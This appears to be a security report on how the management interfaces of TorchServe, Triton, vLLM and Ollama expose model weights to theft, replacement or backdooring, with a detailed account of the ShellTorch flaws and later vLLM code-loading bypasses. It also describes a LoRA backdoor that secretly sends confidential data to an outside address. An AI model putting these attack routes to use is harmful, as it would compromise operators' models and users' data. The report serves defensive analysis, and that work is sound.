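# Inference server management interfaces as routes to reading or replacing model weights

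## How an inference server stores, loads and runs a model

A trained AI model consists mostly of numbers called weights, or parameters, which training adjusts until the model produces useful output. Anyone who has a copy of the weights and knows the order and layout of the calculations that use them can run the model. The largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion parameters, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic.

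An inference server is a program that loads a model's weights and answers requests with the model's output. Examples include TorchServe, NVIDIA's Triton, vLLM and Ollama. Many inference servers have a management interface, a set of functions that other programs can call over a network to load, remove, copy or update models while the server runs. An attacker who reaches this interface may be able to steal the weights or change them. How much the attacker gains depends on where the weights are stored and what the server's process is allowed to read and write.

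### From storage to GPU memory

Kimi-K2.7-Code has about a trillion weights, and its files take up 554 GiB. NVIDIA's *Fast Model Weight Loading* describes a deployment of the model on 16 GPUs in two machines.

Model files usually start out in a remote store, either a public registry such as Hugging Face or storage that the operator rents from a cloud provider. Triton's model repository, the location from which it loads models, can be a local directory or a storage bucket at Google, Amazon or Microsoft, as NVIDIA's *Model Repository* explains. To open a bucket, the server needs credentials, which the operator supplies in environment variables or in a file on the server. The bucket's administrators can read and write the weights, and so can anyone who obtains credentials with those rights. A credential may allow only reading from one bucket, but the Azure option takes an account key, which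 normally gives access to a whole storage account. In version 23.10, Triton contacted private stores compatible with Amazon S3 over unencrypted HTTP by default, so anyone able to intercept that traffic could have read or altered the weights in transit.

The model files are then saved to disk. In the Kimi deployment, the machines shared a file system so that each one didn't have to download its own copy. As a result, anyone who can write to the shared volume can change what every machine will load next time. Hugging Face downloads offer a partial check, because each large file is named after its SHA-256 hash, a fingerprint computed from its contents. NVIDIA recommends recomputing the hashes after moving files, which catches accidental corruption. This does much less against an attacker with write access, who can rename an altered file to match its new hash, unless the operator keeps the original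 hashes somewhere else.

The weights go from disk into main memory. Yoshimura, Chiba and colleagues (2025) traced this step on a machine with four fast disks in *Speeding up Model Loading with fastsafetensors*. The standard loader builds the weights in main memory one block at a time and copies each block to a GPU. The operating system also keeps what it has read in its page cache, a part of main memory that holds recently used files. In their tests, the cache grew to the full size of the model, which was 328 GB for the largest one. A second complete copy of the weights can therefore be in main memory, where the operating system and, in practice, anyone with administrator rights on the machine can read it. Some setups shorten the route. For example, vLLM can stream weights from cloud storage to GPU memory, as vLLM's *Loading models with Run:ai Model Streamer* describes.

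The model runs in GPU memory. *C2CServe* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each needs roughly 140 GB, more than the 96 GB on the GPU used in the paper. Servers therefore split large models across GPUs, giving each one some columns of certain weight matrices and some rows of others. In the Kimi deployment, each GPU held about 37 GiB. Reading one GPU's memory would yield a fragment of the model, although the shared volume still held the whole model.

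When a request arrives, the GPUs apply the model's weights to the input layer by layer, and the server returns the result to the user. The weights do not leave the server during a normal request.

Encryption protects only part of this route. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* recommends encrypting weights at rest and in transit, which covers the copies on disk and on the network. Running the model, however, requires unencrypted weights. Homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data, was not yet usable at the scale of AI inference as of June 2025, according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic. The serving process must therefore hold the weights, or the means to decrypt them, in usable form.

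Hardware enclaves limit which people and programs can access the model weights. An enclave is a protected region of memory that even the operating system's kernel cannot read, and the hardware can issue a signed proof of which code runs inside. Some GPUs support this as well. An enclave keeps out the cloud provider's staff and other programs on the machine, but the serving program runs inside it, so if that program has a function for exporting a model, the enclave will not block it. For models whose theft would be dangerous, the RAND guidance that Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite therefore requires an audit of the enclave's code to ensure that it does not leak the weights.

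### The inference interface and the management interface

Users send inputs and receive outputs through the inference interface, while the management interface is for whoever runs the service. The two may share the same network connection.

TorchServe handles inference and management on separate ports, which are numbers that direct network traffic to particular services on a machine. The security company Oligo, which studied TorchServe in 2023, lists port 8080 for inference, 8081 for management and 8082 for performance figures. In vLLM, a single HTTP server handles chat requests and, in some configurations, requests to update the model's weights, according to vLLM's *Security*. A firewall can close TorchServe's management port and leave inference open, but blocking management calls to vLLM requires a filter that inspects which function each request addresses.

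Whether outsiders can connect depends first on the server's bind address, the network address on which it listens. A server bound to 127.0.0.1 accepts connections only from the same machine. OpenVINO's *Security Considerations* illustrates this setting for another inference server. A server bound to 0.0.0.0 accepts connections through every network interface on the machine, though a firewall or private network may still prevent access from the internet.

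Operators want management functions largely because loading a model is slow and they don't want to stop the service that long for every update. The Kimi model took 76 minutes to load at first, and about 5 after engineers changed the loader and spread the files over more storage units. According to NVIDIA's *Model Management*, Triton can load a new model in the background while the old one keeps serving requests, and in one of its modes it then swaps the two without loss of availability. Operators may also want to run several versions side by side to compare them on live traffic, which PyTorch's *Use Cases* lists as an application of TorchServe.

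Luo and colleagues examined three weeks of records from the Chinese company Alibaba, covering 89 models, and found that the median active model sat idle for 96% of the hours observed. Giving each such model its own GPU would waste most of the hardware, so operators move weights out to main memory or storage and load them again on demand. *PhOSv1* (2026) describes starting many servers in advance and leaving them "asleep" until traffic arrives. *WarmServe* (2025) describes a system that keeps weights from several models in one GPU's memory and evicts the others once one of them is needed. Requests can rise fivefold within two seconds, which is too fast for a human to approve each load. Software therefore calls the management functions automatically, so those functions have to be reachable from somewhere on the network.

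Reinforcement learning is another reason to update the weights on a running server. The model improves by generating answers and receiving scores for them, and the server that generates the answers repeatedly needs the latest weights. vLLM has functions that let a training process send new weights to the server while it runs.

Plenty of deployments need none of this. Triton by default loads its models once at startup and rejects later requests to load or unload.

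### What comes with the weights

A model package can contain code as well as weights. A TorchServe package is a single .mar archive that holds the weights, a handler and any extra files the model needs, such as a list of category names. The handler is a Python script that prepares each input, runs the model and formats the answer. A Triton repository has one folder per model, with numbered subfolders for its versions and usually a configuration file. One type of Triton model is itself a Python script stored in that folder.

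Loading a package can therefore mean running a program that somebody else wrote. NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* warns that Triton does not sandbox such code, which can use the files, credentials and network access of the process that runs it. Permission to add a model to the repository can therefore include permission to run programs on the server. vLLM can also run Python code that ships with a model, through an option that Red Hat lists. A container described in Intel's *Security* guide enables such code by default whenever the model declares it, and logs that it has done so, but the operator can set the container to refuse.

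Even the weight file can carry code. Pickle, the default format for PyTorch weights according to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning*, stores instructions for rebuilding Python objects, and these can include function calls. A hostile file can call a function that runs commands, so loading the file runs them. The problem is old and well understood, but *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025), from the security firm Trail of Bits, still called it pervasive. The firm's scanner restricts which Python components a pickle file may import.

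Safetensors avoids the problem by storing no executable instructions. A file begins with eight bytes that give the length of its header. The header lists the name, type, dimensions and position of each block of weights, and the rest of the file is raw numbers. EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that an external audit found no critical flaw that would let a file run code, though it did find imprecisions in the specification. By March 2025, 621,008 of 1,492,435 models on Hugging Face (42%) had the safetensors label, according to a count by Yoshimura and colleagues.

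GGUF, the format of many models people run with Ollama, is also mainly a container for data. GGML's *GGUF* specification defines it as a binary format with all the information needed to load a model. The file starts with a header and descriptions, followed by the raw weights.

These formats address only one danger. A safetensors file can still hold sabotaged weights, and the same package can include a malicious handler. Servers also store executable code of their own. vLLM, for example, loads compiled code from a cache directory without checking its integrity, so its developers tell operators to protect that directory as carefully as the installation itself.

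### Terms for common flaws

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), an attacker makes a server fetch an address the attacker chose. This helps the attacker because the server can often reach internal systems that the attacker cannot, including the cloud service that gives a machine its credentials.

Path traversal uses a crafted file name to read or write files outside the directory a program is supposed to stay in. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-47487* entry describes a recent case in a Triton plugin, where a user could give a path in place of a model name and reach files outside the model repository.

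Unsafe deserialization means rebuilding stored data in a way that lets the data run code. Opening an untrusted pickle file is the standard example, but configuration files can pose the same risk. Oligo found that TorchServe read one kind of configuration file in a way that let the file load and run Java code.

A CVE is the public identifier of a software flaw, made up of a year and a serial number. The CVSS score rates the flaw's severity from 0 to 10. CVE-2023-43654, an SSRF flaw that Oligo found in TorchServe, has a score of 9.8. The score measures severity for a server the attacker can reach, not how many servers are reachable.

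### Reading, replacing and backdooring weights

Reading the weights means that a usable copy leaves the operator's control. One GPU's share of a large model is not enough to run it, so the attacker needs read access to the full set of weights and a way to send out what may be hundreds of gigabytes. The service can keep running as before.

Replacing the weights makes another model answer under the same name. An attacker needs either write access to the repository or access to a management function that loads a model or updates its weights. The attacker does not need to have seen the original, but a crude substitute may be noticed because it answers everyday requests differently.

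Backdooring a model means altering its weights so that it misbehaves on inputs the attacker chose and acts normally otherwise, so ordinary use does not reveal the change. The attacker must get the altered weights into the server, as in a replacement, and must also preserve the original's normal behaviour. The attacker will usually have to read the original weights first unless they are public, in which case anyone can prepare the altered version in advance.

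An attacker can change how a model behaves by adding a small file of weights called a LoRA adapter. Red Hat's *LoRA backdoor threat* (2026) reproduces one such attack by the research group originsec. The adapter is 35 MB, and training it took one GPU and 270 examples. When a model with the adapter encounters confidential pharmaceutical data, it sends a copy to an outside address and then replies normally. An operator who tested the model on other subjects would be unlikely to notice.

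Remote code execution, the ability to run one's own program on a server over the network, usually makes all three goals achievable. The serving process must be able to read the weights, and the attacker's program typically inherits that access. *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, an account of flaws in that server by the security company Wiz, lists model theft and manipulated responses among the possible results of a takeover. The attacker's program is also subject to the process's limits. If the process can only read the repository, the attacker cannot change the stored files, but may still be able to alter the copy in memory, a change that lasts until the next restart. If the network blocks outgoing connections, getting the weights out becomes harder.

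Imitating a model through its inference interface achieves none of the three. The attacker sends many questions, collects the answers and trains a second model on them. Security catalogues often call this "model stealing" or "model extraction", terms that RAND also uses for the theft of weight files. The imitation may be good enough to hurt the owner's business, but the original weights have not left the server, and other users still get answers from the unaltered model.

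## What the management interfaces of TorchServe, Triton, vLLM and Ollama can do

TorchServe, Triton and vLLM have no function meant for sending a model's weights out of the server. Ollama has one, which uploads a model to a registry. All four servers have functions that can change the weights. These are always on in Ollama but off by default in current versions of the other three.

### TorchServe

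Amazon and Meta ran TorchServe jointly, but PyTorch now says it is no longer actively maintained and that no bug fixes or security patches are planned. PyTorch archived the code repository on August 7, 2025, making it read-only. Anyone can still install the old releases. The last one, 0.12.0, came out on September 30, 2024, according to PyTorch's *TorchServe is a tool for serving neural net models for inference*.

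The management port has functions to register and remove models, list and describe registered models, change a model's number of worker processes, and set its default version. PyTorch's *Management API* also lists a function that renews access keys.

Registering a model is the most powerful of these. The caller gives the location of a .mar archive, either in the server's model folder or at a web address from which TorchServe downloads it. The caller can also choose a different handler from the one the archive specifies, if it is already among the server's Python modules. A new model gets no workers unless the caller asks for some, and it can't answer requests until it has at least one.

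By default, TorchServe accepts model archives from any URL. PyTorch's *Advanced configuration* describes the `allowed_urls` setting, which operators can use to restrict downloads to approved addresses. TorchServe can also fetch encrypted archives from Amazon S3 if the operator puts Amazon credentials in the server's environment variables. Workers can read every environment variable by default, so code that arrives with one model can read the credentials used to fetch another. PyTorch acknowledges this risk and provides a setting that hides chosen variables from workers.

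The other functions do less. Changing the default version only switches between already registered versions, so a caller could bring back an older model but not introduce a new one. Changing the number of workers can cut off requests in progress. Listing and describing models returns their names, versions, archive locations, process numbers and memory use, but not their weights.

TorchServe 0.11.1, released on July 18, 2024, changed two defaults. One change makes the server reject requests to register or remove models once it is running, unless the operator has enabled them. PyTorch's *Model API Control* explains that a user might otherwise upload malicious code in the form of a model or delete a model in use. An operator can lift the block in the configuration file, with an environment variable or with the `--enable-model-api` option at launch. The launch option can't restore the block if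 the configuration file has lifted it. The block covers only registration and removal, so requests to change workers or default versions still work.

The second change, announced in PyTorch's release notes, was to require access keys. TorchServe creates three keys at startup and writes them to a file in its working directory. One is for inference, one is for management, and the third is for generating replacements for the other two. The owner can therefore give users the inference key and keep the management key, as PyTorch's *TorchServe token authorization API* suggests. Inference and management keys expire after 60 minutes by default. The third key has no expiry time in PyTorch's example file, so anyone who can read the server's key file could keep generating management keys until the server shuts down.

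Operators can switch the keys off, and PyTorch's quick-start commands for running language models do so. The configuration guide still states that TorchServe has no native authentication. That statement contradicts the newer documentation and probably predates version 0.11.1. A server running an older release has neither protection by default.

Besides its HTTP ports, TorchServe has two ports for gRPC, a protocol for calling functions across a network: 7070 for inference and 7071 for management. All of these ports listen only on 127.0.0.1 by default. The operator can set the inference and management addresses separately, so inference can be open to the network while management stays reachable only from the machine itself. An operator who opens all the addresses and relies on a firewall needs to block both the HTTP and gRPC management ports.

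### Triton

Triton's model control mode determines whether the set of loaded models can change while the server runs. The default, "none", fixes the set at startup. Triton then rejects load and unload requests and ignores changes to the model repository, so an attacker's changes to the files take effect only after a restart.

In "poll" mode, Triton checks the repository at intervals and loads whatever has changed. It still rejects load and unload requests, so the management interface can't change a model, but anyone who can write to the repository can. Depending on the model's settings, adding a new version folder may be enough to make Triton serve that version by default. Editing a model's configuration file also makes Triton reload or update the model. NVIDIA advises against using this mode in production for reliability reasons, because Triton may read the repository while someone is still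 changing it.

"Explicit" mode turns on Triton's load and unload functions. Triton starts with only the models the operator chose at launch, or with none, and then loads and unloads models on request. The mode isn't the default, but NVIDIA uses it in the quick-start example for release 26.04. A person who follows that example and later puts the server on a network will have the load function on without having separately decided to enable it.

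A load request can contain just the name of a model in the repository, or it can also include a configuration, which Triton uses in place of the stored one, and the model's files. If the request includes files, Triton loads the model from a directory made up of those files, according to *tritonclient.http*, NVIDIA's reference for a Python client library. The caller must send a configuration with the files. In explicit mode, somebody with access to the load function can therefore replace a model even if the repository is read-only. NVIDIA warns that dynamic updates, whether by request or by polling, can lead to arbitrary code execution.

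Other functions list the repository's contents and return each model's configuration and a description of its inputs and outputs. None of them returns the weights, but the list gives an attacker the model names required in a load request.

Triton's shared-memory functions let a program on the same machine put its input in a region of memory that Triton can also open, and have Triton write the output there. This avoids sending large inputs over a network connection. The program first registers the region by giving it a name and stating its operating-system key, its size and where the data begins. A parallel function registers GPU memory. The regions are supposed to hold inputs and outputs, not weights. NVIDIA's pre-built server has these functions on even when all the users are on other machines and have no use for them.

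The pre-built server also lets callers read and change its server-wide log settings. Someone diagnosing a fault can get more detailed logs without restarting the server, but an intruder can use the same settings to reduce what is logged. Similar functions control tracing, which records how individual requests move through the server, although tracing is off by default.

Triton accepts HTTP and gRPC requests without credentials by default, and each protocol carries both inference and management functions. NVIDIA designed the server mainly to run inside a larger system, where a gateway checks who is calling before Triton receives the request. NVIDIA's *Inference Protocols and APIs* describes a beta feature that can make Triton itself require one credential for inference and another for model control. The operator sets this separately for HTTP and gRPC, so restricting only one leaves the other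 open. PyTriton, a Python package built on Triton, divides the functions into nine groups that an operator can restrict. Shared memory, the model repository and logging are separate groups, so requiring a password only for model loading would leave the log settings open.

### vLLM

An operator chooses vLLM's base model at launch and normally restarts the server to serve a different one. However, several optional functions in its management interface can change how the model behaves, or replace its weights, without a restart.

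vLLM can load and unload LoRA adapters while it runs if two settings are on. `--enable-lora` lets the server use adapters, and `VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING=True` allows changes to them at runtime. Adapters that the operator loads at launch need only the first setting. vLLM's developers warn that loading adapters at runtime is not secure and advise against enabling it where untrusted clients can connect.

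vLLM's weight-update functions for reinforcement learning can replace all of the model's weights. According to vLLM's *Weight Transfer*, the network calls coordinate the update, while the weights usually travel over a faster connection between GPUs. The operator has to choose a transfer method when starting the server to use these functions. They do not move weights out of the server.

One function in the same group returns the version label of the weights the server last accepted, and another changes that label without changing the weights. The label is useful for keeping a training run in order, but it isn't evidence of which weights are in memory, because anyone who can call the second function can set it to anything.

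vLLM's documentation is inconsistent about when the weight-update functions are available over HTTP. According to the weight-transfer guide, they require `VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE=1`, which turns on developer functions. The security guide lists the main update function among the controls available on any server that generates text, without mentioning the setting in that entry. The first account is more specific and is probably right for the current version, but an operator would be wise to check whether the installed server responds to requests for these functions before relying on it.

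Development mode also turns on functions that show the server's detailed configuration, clear its caches and put the model to sleep. The most powerful function, meant for debugging, runs any method of vLLM's engine, the part of the program that holds the model and does the calculations. What it can do to the weights depends on the engine's methods, which include at least those that update the weights. vLLM's developers call the function "extremely dangerous" and tell operators never to use development mode in production.

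If the weight-transfer guide is right, people who use vLLM for reinforcement learning can update weights over HTTP only with a setting that also turns on the debugging function. The security guide says not to use that setting in production. A training cluster may not count as production, but it can hold a company's most valuable weights, sometimes before anyone outside the company has seen the model.

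Launching vLLM with `--grpc-port` opens a second port with an inference service and a control service. The control service provides another way to start weight updates, if the operator has configured them. It can also pause the model, put it to sleep, and in some setups shut down the engine. It has no authentication or encryption, and it listens on the same network address as the HTTP server. Making the HTTP server reachable from other machines therefore exposes the control service too, unless a firewall blocks its port. vLLM's developers intend the control service only for programs that run together on a trusted network.

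Operators can also install plugins that add functions to the HTTP server. vLLM loads these plugins only if the operator names them in `VLLM_PLUGINS`. The developers tell operators to treat a plugin as part of the server's trusted code, since it can call the engine directly and replace standard vLLM functions. An inventory of a vLLM server is therefore incomplete unless it covers the server's plugins.

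### Ollama

Ollama is popular for running models on a personal computer, and its interface is designed for one person who both queries and manages the models. All functions share one port, 11434. As of version 0.5.5 (January 2025), these include chat and text generation as well as pulling, pushing, creating, copying and deleting models. The server requires no credentials for any of them. By default, it listens only on 127.0.0.1.

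Pulling downloads a model from a registry, usually Ollama's own. If the server already has a model with that name, pulling updates it to the registry's current version. Creating a model builds it from one already on the server or from GGUF or safetensors files that the caller uploads. The caller can add a LoRA adapter or change the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. If the name is already taken, the new model replaces the old one, and users who request that name get the replacement.

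Copying a model in Ollama only gives it a second name on the same server, whereas pushing uploads its weights to a registry. Ollama's registry requires the server's cryptographic key to be linked to an account, but the server does not authenticate the person who requests the upload.

Ollama loads a model into memory when a user names it in an ordinary request, rather than through a management function, and unloads it after about five minutes without use. In Triton's explicit mode, the operator can require a credential to load models while leaving inference open. Ollama has no equivalent, so any user can load any model on the server.

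### Functions and defaults compared

The table covers what each function is meant to do. The Triton and vLLM entries follow the documentation online in December 2026.

| Server and version | Function | On by default | Authentication by default | Effect on weights in intended use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TorchServe before 0.11.1 | Register or remove a model | Yes | None | Adds or removes a model |
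| TorchServe 0.11.1 to 0.12.0 | Register or remove a model | No | Management key | Adds or removes a model |
| TorchServe 0.11.1 to 0.12.0 | Set the default version | Yes | Management key | Switches between registered versions |
| TorchServe 0.11.1 to 0.12.0 | List, describe, change workers | Yes | Management key | None |
| Triton, December 2026 | List the repository, read configurations | Yes | None | None |
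| Triton, December 2026 | Load or unload by request | No, needs explicit mode | None | Can replace a model, including with files in the request |
| Triton, December 2026 | Reload when repository files change | No, needs poll mode | Not a network function; depends on file permissions | Replaces a model |
| Triton, December 2026 | Shared memory, log settings | Yes, in the pre-built server | None | None |
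| vLLM, December 2026 | Load or unload an adapter | No | None unless the operator sets an API key | Alters behaviour with additional weights |
| vLLM, December 2026 | Update weights over HTTP | No, according to the weight-transfer guide | None | Replaces weights in memory |
| vLLM, December 2026 | Run engine methods | No, needs development mode | None | Depends on the method |
| vLLM, December 2026 | gRPC control service | No | None | Can start configured weight updates |
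| Ollama 0.5.5 | Pull, create | Yes | None | Adds or replaces a model |
| Ollama 0.5.5 | Copy, delete | Yes | None | Duplicates or removes a model on the server |
| Ollama 0.5.5 | Push | Yes | None for the caller | Sends a copy to a registry |

The changes in the last column differ in whether they affect files on disk. A weight update in vLLM changes the copy in memory, so a restart from clean files undoes it. Ollama saves the models it pulls or creates to disk, so they remain after a restart. Removing a model from TorchServe takes it out of service, while deleting one in Ollama also removes any of its files that no other model uses.

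### Separating users from administrators

TorchServe divides management from inference most clearly, with separate ports and, since version 0.11.1, separate keys. If an operator opens the management port by mistake, a caller still needs the management key, and even with the key can't register a model unless the operator has enabled that function. TorchServe has the most cautious defaults of the four servers, but unfortunately it no longer gets security patches.

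Triton and vLLM put most of their management functions on the same ports as inference and rely on the operator to leave the risky ones off. This works well for operators who never need to change a model while the server runs, but once they turn on a risky function, access to the inference port may be enough to use it. Triton can require a separate credential for loading models. In vLLM, the API key that users need for chat also lets them load an adapter if the operator has enabled adapter loading, and the HTTP weight-update functions don't require the key.

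Ollama does not separate chat from model management. An operator who wants to let others chat without letting them delete or replace models has to put a proxy in front of the server that forwards only chat requests.

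## Loading a model as a way to run code: ShellTorch and later flaws

On many inference servers, anyone who can choose which model package to load can run programs on the server. The load function fetches the package, and loading it runs any code it contains. Oligo took control of TorchServe this way in 2023. vLLM later had several flaws of the same kind, and Triton and SGLang, another inference server, have also had loading flaws.

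### Testing the argument

Callers of the load functions in TorchServe and Triton can supply their own model package, but in vLLM the operator chooses the base model at launch. To get a malicious model into vLLM, an attacker normally has to publish one that the operator decides to use or alter files that the operator already trusts.

TorchServe runs the Python code in an archive by design, as PyTorch's *Security Policy* explains. In the release notes for version 0.9.0 (2023), TorchServe's developers wrote that running an archive "effectively is running arbitrary python code" and advised users to unzip and inspect archives first.

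Formats such as safetensors contain no executable instructions, so an attacker who could supply only a safetensors file could change the model's answers but could not run programs on the server. A GGUF file contains more metadata for the server to interpret, which leaves more room for mistakes.

However, servers rarely load a weight file by itself. vLLM also reads the model's configuration file, which can name Python code for vLLM to download or import. In the vLLM flaws discussed later in this section, the danger came from the configuration or from scripts in a model's repository, so storing the weights as safetensors would not have helped.

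TorchServe runs a model's handler only after the model has a worker process, so loading a model doesn't always run its code immediately. This delay gives little protection, because the caller who registers the model can also request workers.

PyTorch warns that running TorchServe in a container does not guarantee isolation from an untrusted archive. An attacker who only wants the weights may not need to escape the container, because the archive's code has the same access to them as the serving process.

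So the argument holds for TorchServe even when the software works as its developers intended. For vLLM, it holds if the operator has allowed code included with a model to run, or if a flaw lets that code run without the operator's permission.

### How ShellTorch worked

Oligo Security reported its findings to Amazon and Meta on July 23, 2023, and sent them a full report on August 7. It announced the findings publicly on October 3 under the name ShellTorch.

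The researchers had installed TorchServe with a sample model, following the official guide. Its management interface listened on 0.0.0.0, although it was documented as reachable only by programs on the same machine. It also required no credentials, so anyone who could connect to the port could ask the server to load a model.

TorchServe checked each model's address against the `allowed_urls` setting, but the default permitted every web address and every local file. The documentation covered this setting under performance tuning, where an operator looking for security settings could easily miss it. The default let an outsider make the server download a file from a machine they controlled and save it in the model folder. This flaw, CVE-2023-43654, affects versions 0.1.0 to 0.8.1, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-43654* (2023), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software.

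The flaw counts as server-side request forgery, which can give an attacker access to internal systems, but the greater danger was that TorchServe would load what it had downloaded.

The downloaded package could include its own handler script, which TorchServe runs as a normal part of serving the model. An attacker could put any code in the handler and have it run without exploiting another flaw. Oligo called this the easier form of the attack.

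Oligo found a second way to run code, through TorchServe's handling of YAML, a text format for configuration files. TorchServe can chain several models together into a workflow, and a YAML file in the workflow's archive describes how they connect. The server read this file with SnakeYAML, a Java library, in a mode that created any kind of Java object the file named. An attacker could write a file that made the server load and run Java code while it was still registering the workflow, before any handler had to start.

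Google had published the weakness in SnakeYAML, CVE-2022-1471, in December 2022, nearly eight months before Oligo contacted Amazon and Meta. In the public CVE list entry, MITRE's *CVE-2022-1471* (2022), Google recommended a restricted reading mode for files from untrusted sources. Oligo found three functions in TorchServe that used the unrestricted mode.

TorchServe also had a path traversal flaw, CVE-2023-48299, because it did not check file names when it unpacked an archive. A crafted name could place a file outside the model's folder, anywhere the process had permission to write. If that file replaced a Python script that the server later loaded, the attacker's code would run. An attacker who could already supply a handler gained little from the flaw. It was more useful for fooling an operator who had read the handler and found it harmless. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-1972* mentions a related danger,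 that the flaw could help attackers hide harmful code in public models.

### What the patches changed

PyTorch released version 0.8.2 on August 28, 2023, five weeks before Oligo's announcement. The fixes came in several releases:

| Problem | Release | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe YAML parser (CVE-2022-1471) | 0.8.2 | Newer version of SnakeYAML |
| URL check that accepted any address (CVE-2023-43654) | 0.8.2 | A warning when the operator keeps the default; the default stayed the same |
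| Management interface reachable from other machines | 0.9.0 | Default address changed from 0.0.0.0 to 127.0.0.1 |
| Path traversal in archives (CVE-2023-48299) | 0.9.0 | Check of file paths before unpacking |
| Bypass of a restricted URL list (CVE-2024-35198) | 0.11.0 | Stricter check before downloading |

The organisations involved gave conflicting accounts of whether version 0.8.2 fixed the flaws. AWS told customers in *Reported TorchServe Issue (CVE-2023-43654)* (2023) that the release resolved both the URL flaw and the parser flaw, and that users of its managed SageMaker service were not affected. SecurityWeek's *Critical TorchServe Flaws Could Expose AI Infrastructure of Major Companies* quoted a Meta spokesperson as saying that the August patches had made the attack "moot". But Singapore's Cyber Security Agency told users in *Multiple Critical Vulnerabilities in Python TorchServe Library*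 (2023) that the update did not resolve CVE-2023-43654 and that they had to restrict the permitted addresses themselves.

The Singapore agency was right. CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2023/VULN369* (2023), from the security team of France's research network, reproduces the TorchServe maintainers' advisory, which describes the change as a warning and makes users responsible for configuring the setting. A server running 0.8.2 with a reachable management port and the default URL list would still load a stranger's package and run its handler. Meta's statement was correct only for attacks that relied on the YAML parser.

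In *ShellTorch Patch Availability*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, Monroe asked on behalf of Intel's security response team whether a fuller fix was coming, because the team didn't want to patch twice. A TorchServe developer replied that 0.8.2 had patched all the major issues, and that Oligo's remark about a mere warning referred to missing changes in the documentation. The developer listed those changes, most of which replaced 0.0.0.0 with 127.0.0.1 in the documentation and container examples. The changes made it harder to expose a server by accident but did not change the URL check.

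PyTorch never changed the default list, and even operators who restricted it themselves were not fully protected until version 0.11.0. According to Corgea's *TorchServe vulnerable to bypass of allowed_urls configuration*, a specially written URL could still get a file into the model folder. TorchServe then treated the file as local and stopped checking its source.

The change of address was also incomplete. AWS's *Issue with PyTorch TorchServe* (2024) covers CVE-2024-35199, a flaw in versions up to 0.10.0 in which the two gRPC ports were not restricted to the local machine. An operator could upgrade to 0.9.0, see that the HTTP management port was closed to outsiders, and still have a gRPC management port open. The access keys and the block on registering models, both added in version 0.11.1, address the underlying problem more directly because they limit who can choose a package.

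### Why the severity scores differ

CVE-2023-43654 has at least three severity scores. TorchServe's maintainers gave it 7.2 out of 10, the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD) gave it 9.8, and GitHub gave it 10.0. The Register attributed the 7.2 to the security company Snyk, but that score also appears in the maintainers' advisory.

All three scores are based on an attacker who can reach the server over a network, needs no credentials and doesn't have to trick anybody, but they differ on the damage. The maintainers assumed a small loss of confidential data, small unauthorised changes and no interruption of service. GitHub assumed severe damage in all three respects. The 9.8 score, whose components appear in OSV's *PYSEC-2026-553* (2026), is based on the same severe damage. GitHub's score is slightly higher because GitHub also assumed that the harm spreads beyond TorchServe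 to other systems.

The higher scores describe the flaw better than the maintainers' score of 7.2 because TorchServe runs code from the file it downloads. A 7.2 would be reasonable if the server only downloaded and stored the file.

The parser flaw has different scores partly because organisations rated different things. Google scored it 8.3 as a general weakness in the SnakeYAML library, while TorchServe's maintainers scored it 9.9 for their own product. The maintainers' score also conflicts with their advisory's title. OSV's *GHSA-4mqg-h5jf-j9m7* (2023) is titled "TorchServe Pre-Auth Remote Code Execution", meaning the attacker needs no account, but the score is for an attacker who already has some access. The title is more accurate, because TorchServe had no authentication at the time.

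Intruder's *CVE-2023-48299* gives the archive flaw a score of 5.3, which assumes that an attacker could make limited changes to data and read nothing. That seems low, given that Oligo had described how overwriting a script could lead to code execution.

Many organisations use these scores to decide what to fix first. The maintainers scored the parser flaw well above the URL flaw, although an attacker did not need the parser flaw. An operator who followed their scores and put off fixing the URL flaw would have remained exposed to the easier attack.

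### What Oligo showed and what it inferred

Oligo showed that an outsider could run code on a TorchServe server with the default configuration, and published a demonstration that anyone could reproduce with container images. Its researchers also say they compromised servers around the world. Their technical account describes their tests and a scan for reachable servers, but gives no details of any such break-in.

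Soon after the disclosure, a working exploit combining the URL flaw with the parser flaw appeared in Metasploit, a widely used collection of attack tools maintained by Rapid7. The Register reported that, as of October 4, 2023, Amazon, Meta and Oligo had seen no sign that attackers had used ShellTorch.

Oligo's announcement lists viewing, changing, stealing and deleting models among the possible consequences, but Oligo does not report having copied a model out of a server. Its inference that attackers could steal models is sound as far as access is concerned, but Oligo did not test whether an attacker could send a large set of weights out of a company's network unnoticed.

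The evidence that an attacker could replace a model is stronger. The attack makes the server load a package the attacker chose, which is most of what replacing a model requires.

Oligo also uploaded a model with a malicious YAML file to Hugging Face and found that the site did not scan the file. If an operator downloads and loads such a model, it could compromise a server even when the management port is closed, because the attacker never has to contact the server.

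### Malicious repositories in vLLM

To attack vLLM through model loading, an attacker needs influence over the repository from which it loads, not access to its management interface. The attacker could publish a model that looks useful, take over an existing repository, or write to the directory where the operator keeps local copies.

vLLM's main defence is the `trust_remote_code` setting. When it is off, vLLM is supposed to ignore Python code that comes with a model. Researchers found several ways in which the code ran anyway.

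NVD's *CVE-2025-66448 Detail* covers the earliest of these flaws, which the developers fixed in vLLM 0.11.1. A model's configuration can contain an `auto_map` entry, which tells the server where to find the Python code for parts of the model. For one family of models, vLLM fetched and ran this code even if the operator had turned `trust_remote_code` off. The code could come from a repository other than the one the operator had chosen, so an operator could have inspected the chosen repository and found only weights and a configuration file.

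The next flaw, CVE-2026-22807, was broader. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-22807 Detail* (2026), versions from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0 loaded `auto_map` code without checking the setting when determining the model's type. The code ran at startup, before the server handled any requests, so neither a firewall in front of the inference port nor a password would have stopped it. The flaw also applied to local directories, so someone who had permission only to write model files could gain control of the serving process.

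Version 0.14.0 fixed that, but vLLM's files for two model families, NemotronVL and KimiK25, still hardcoded `trust_remote_code` to on. One file did this when loading the part of the model that processes images, and the other when loading a tool that prepares images. vLLM would therefore trust the code for those parts even if an operator had turned the setting off.

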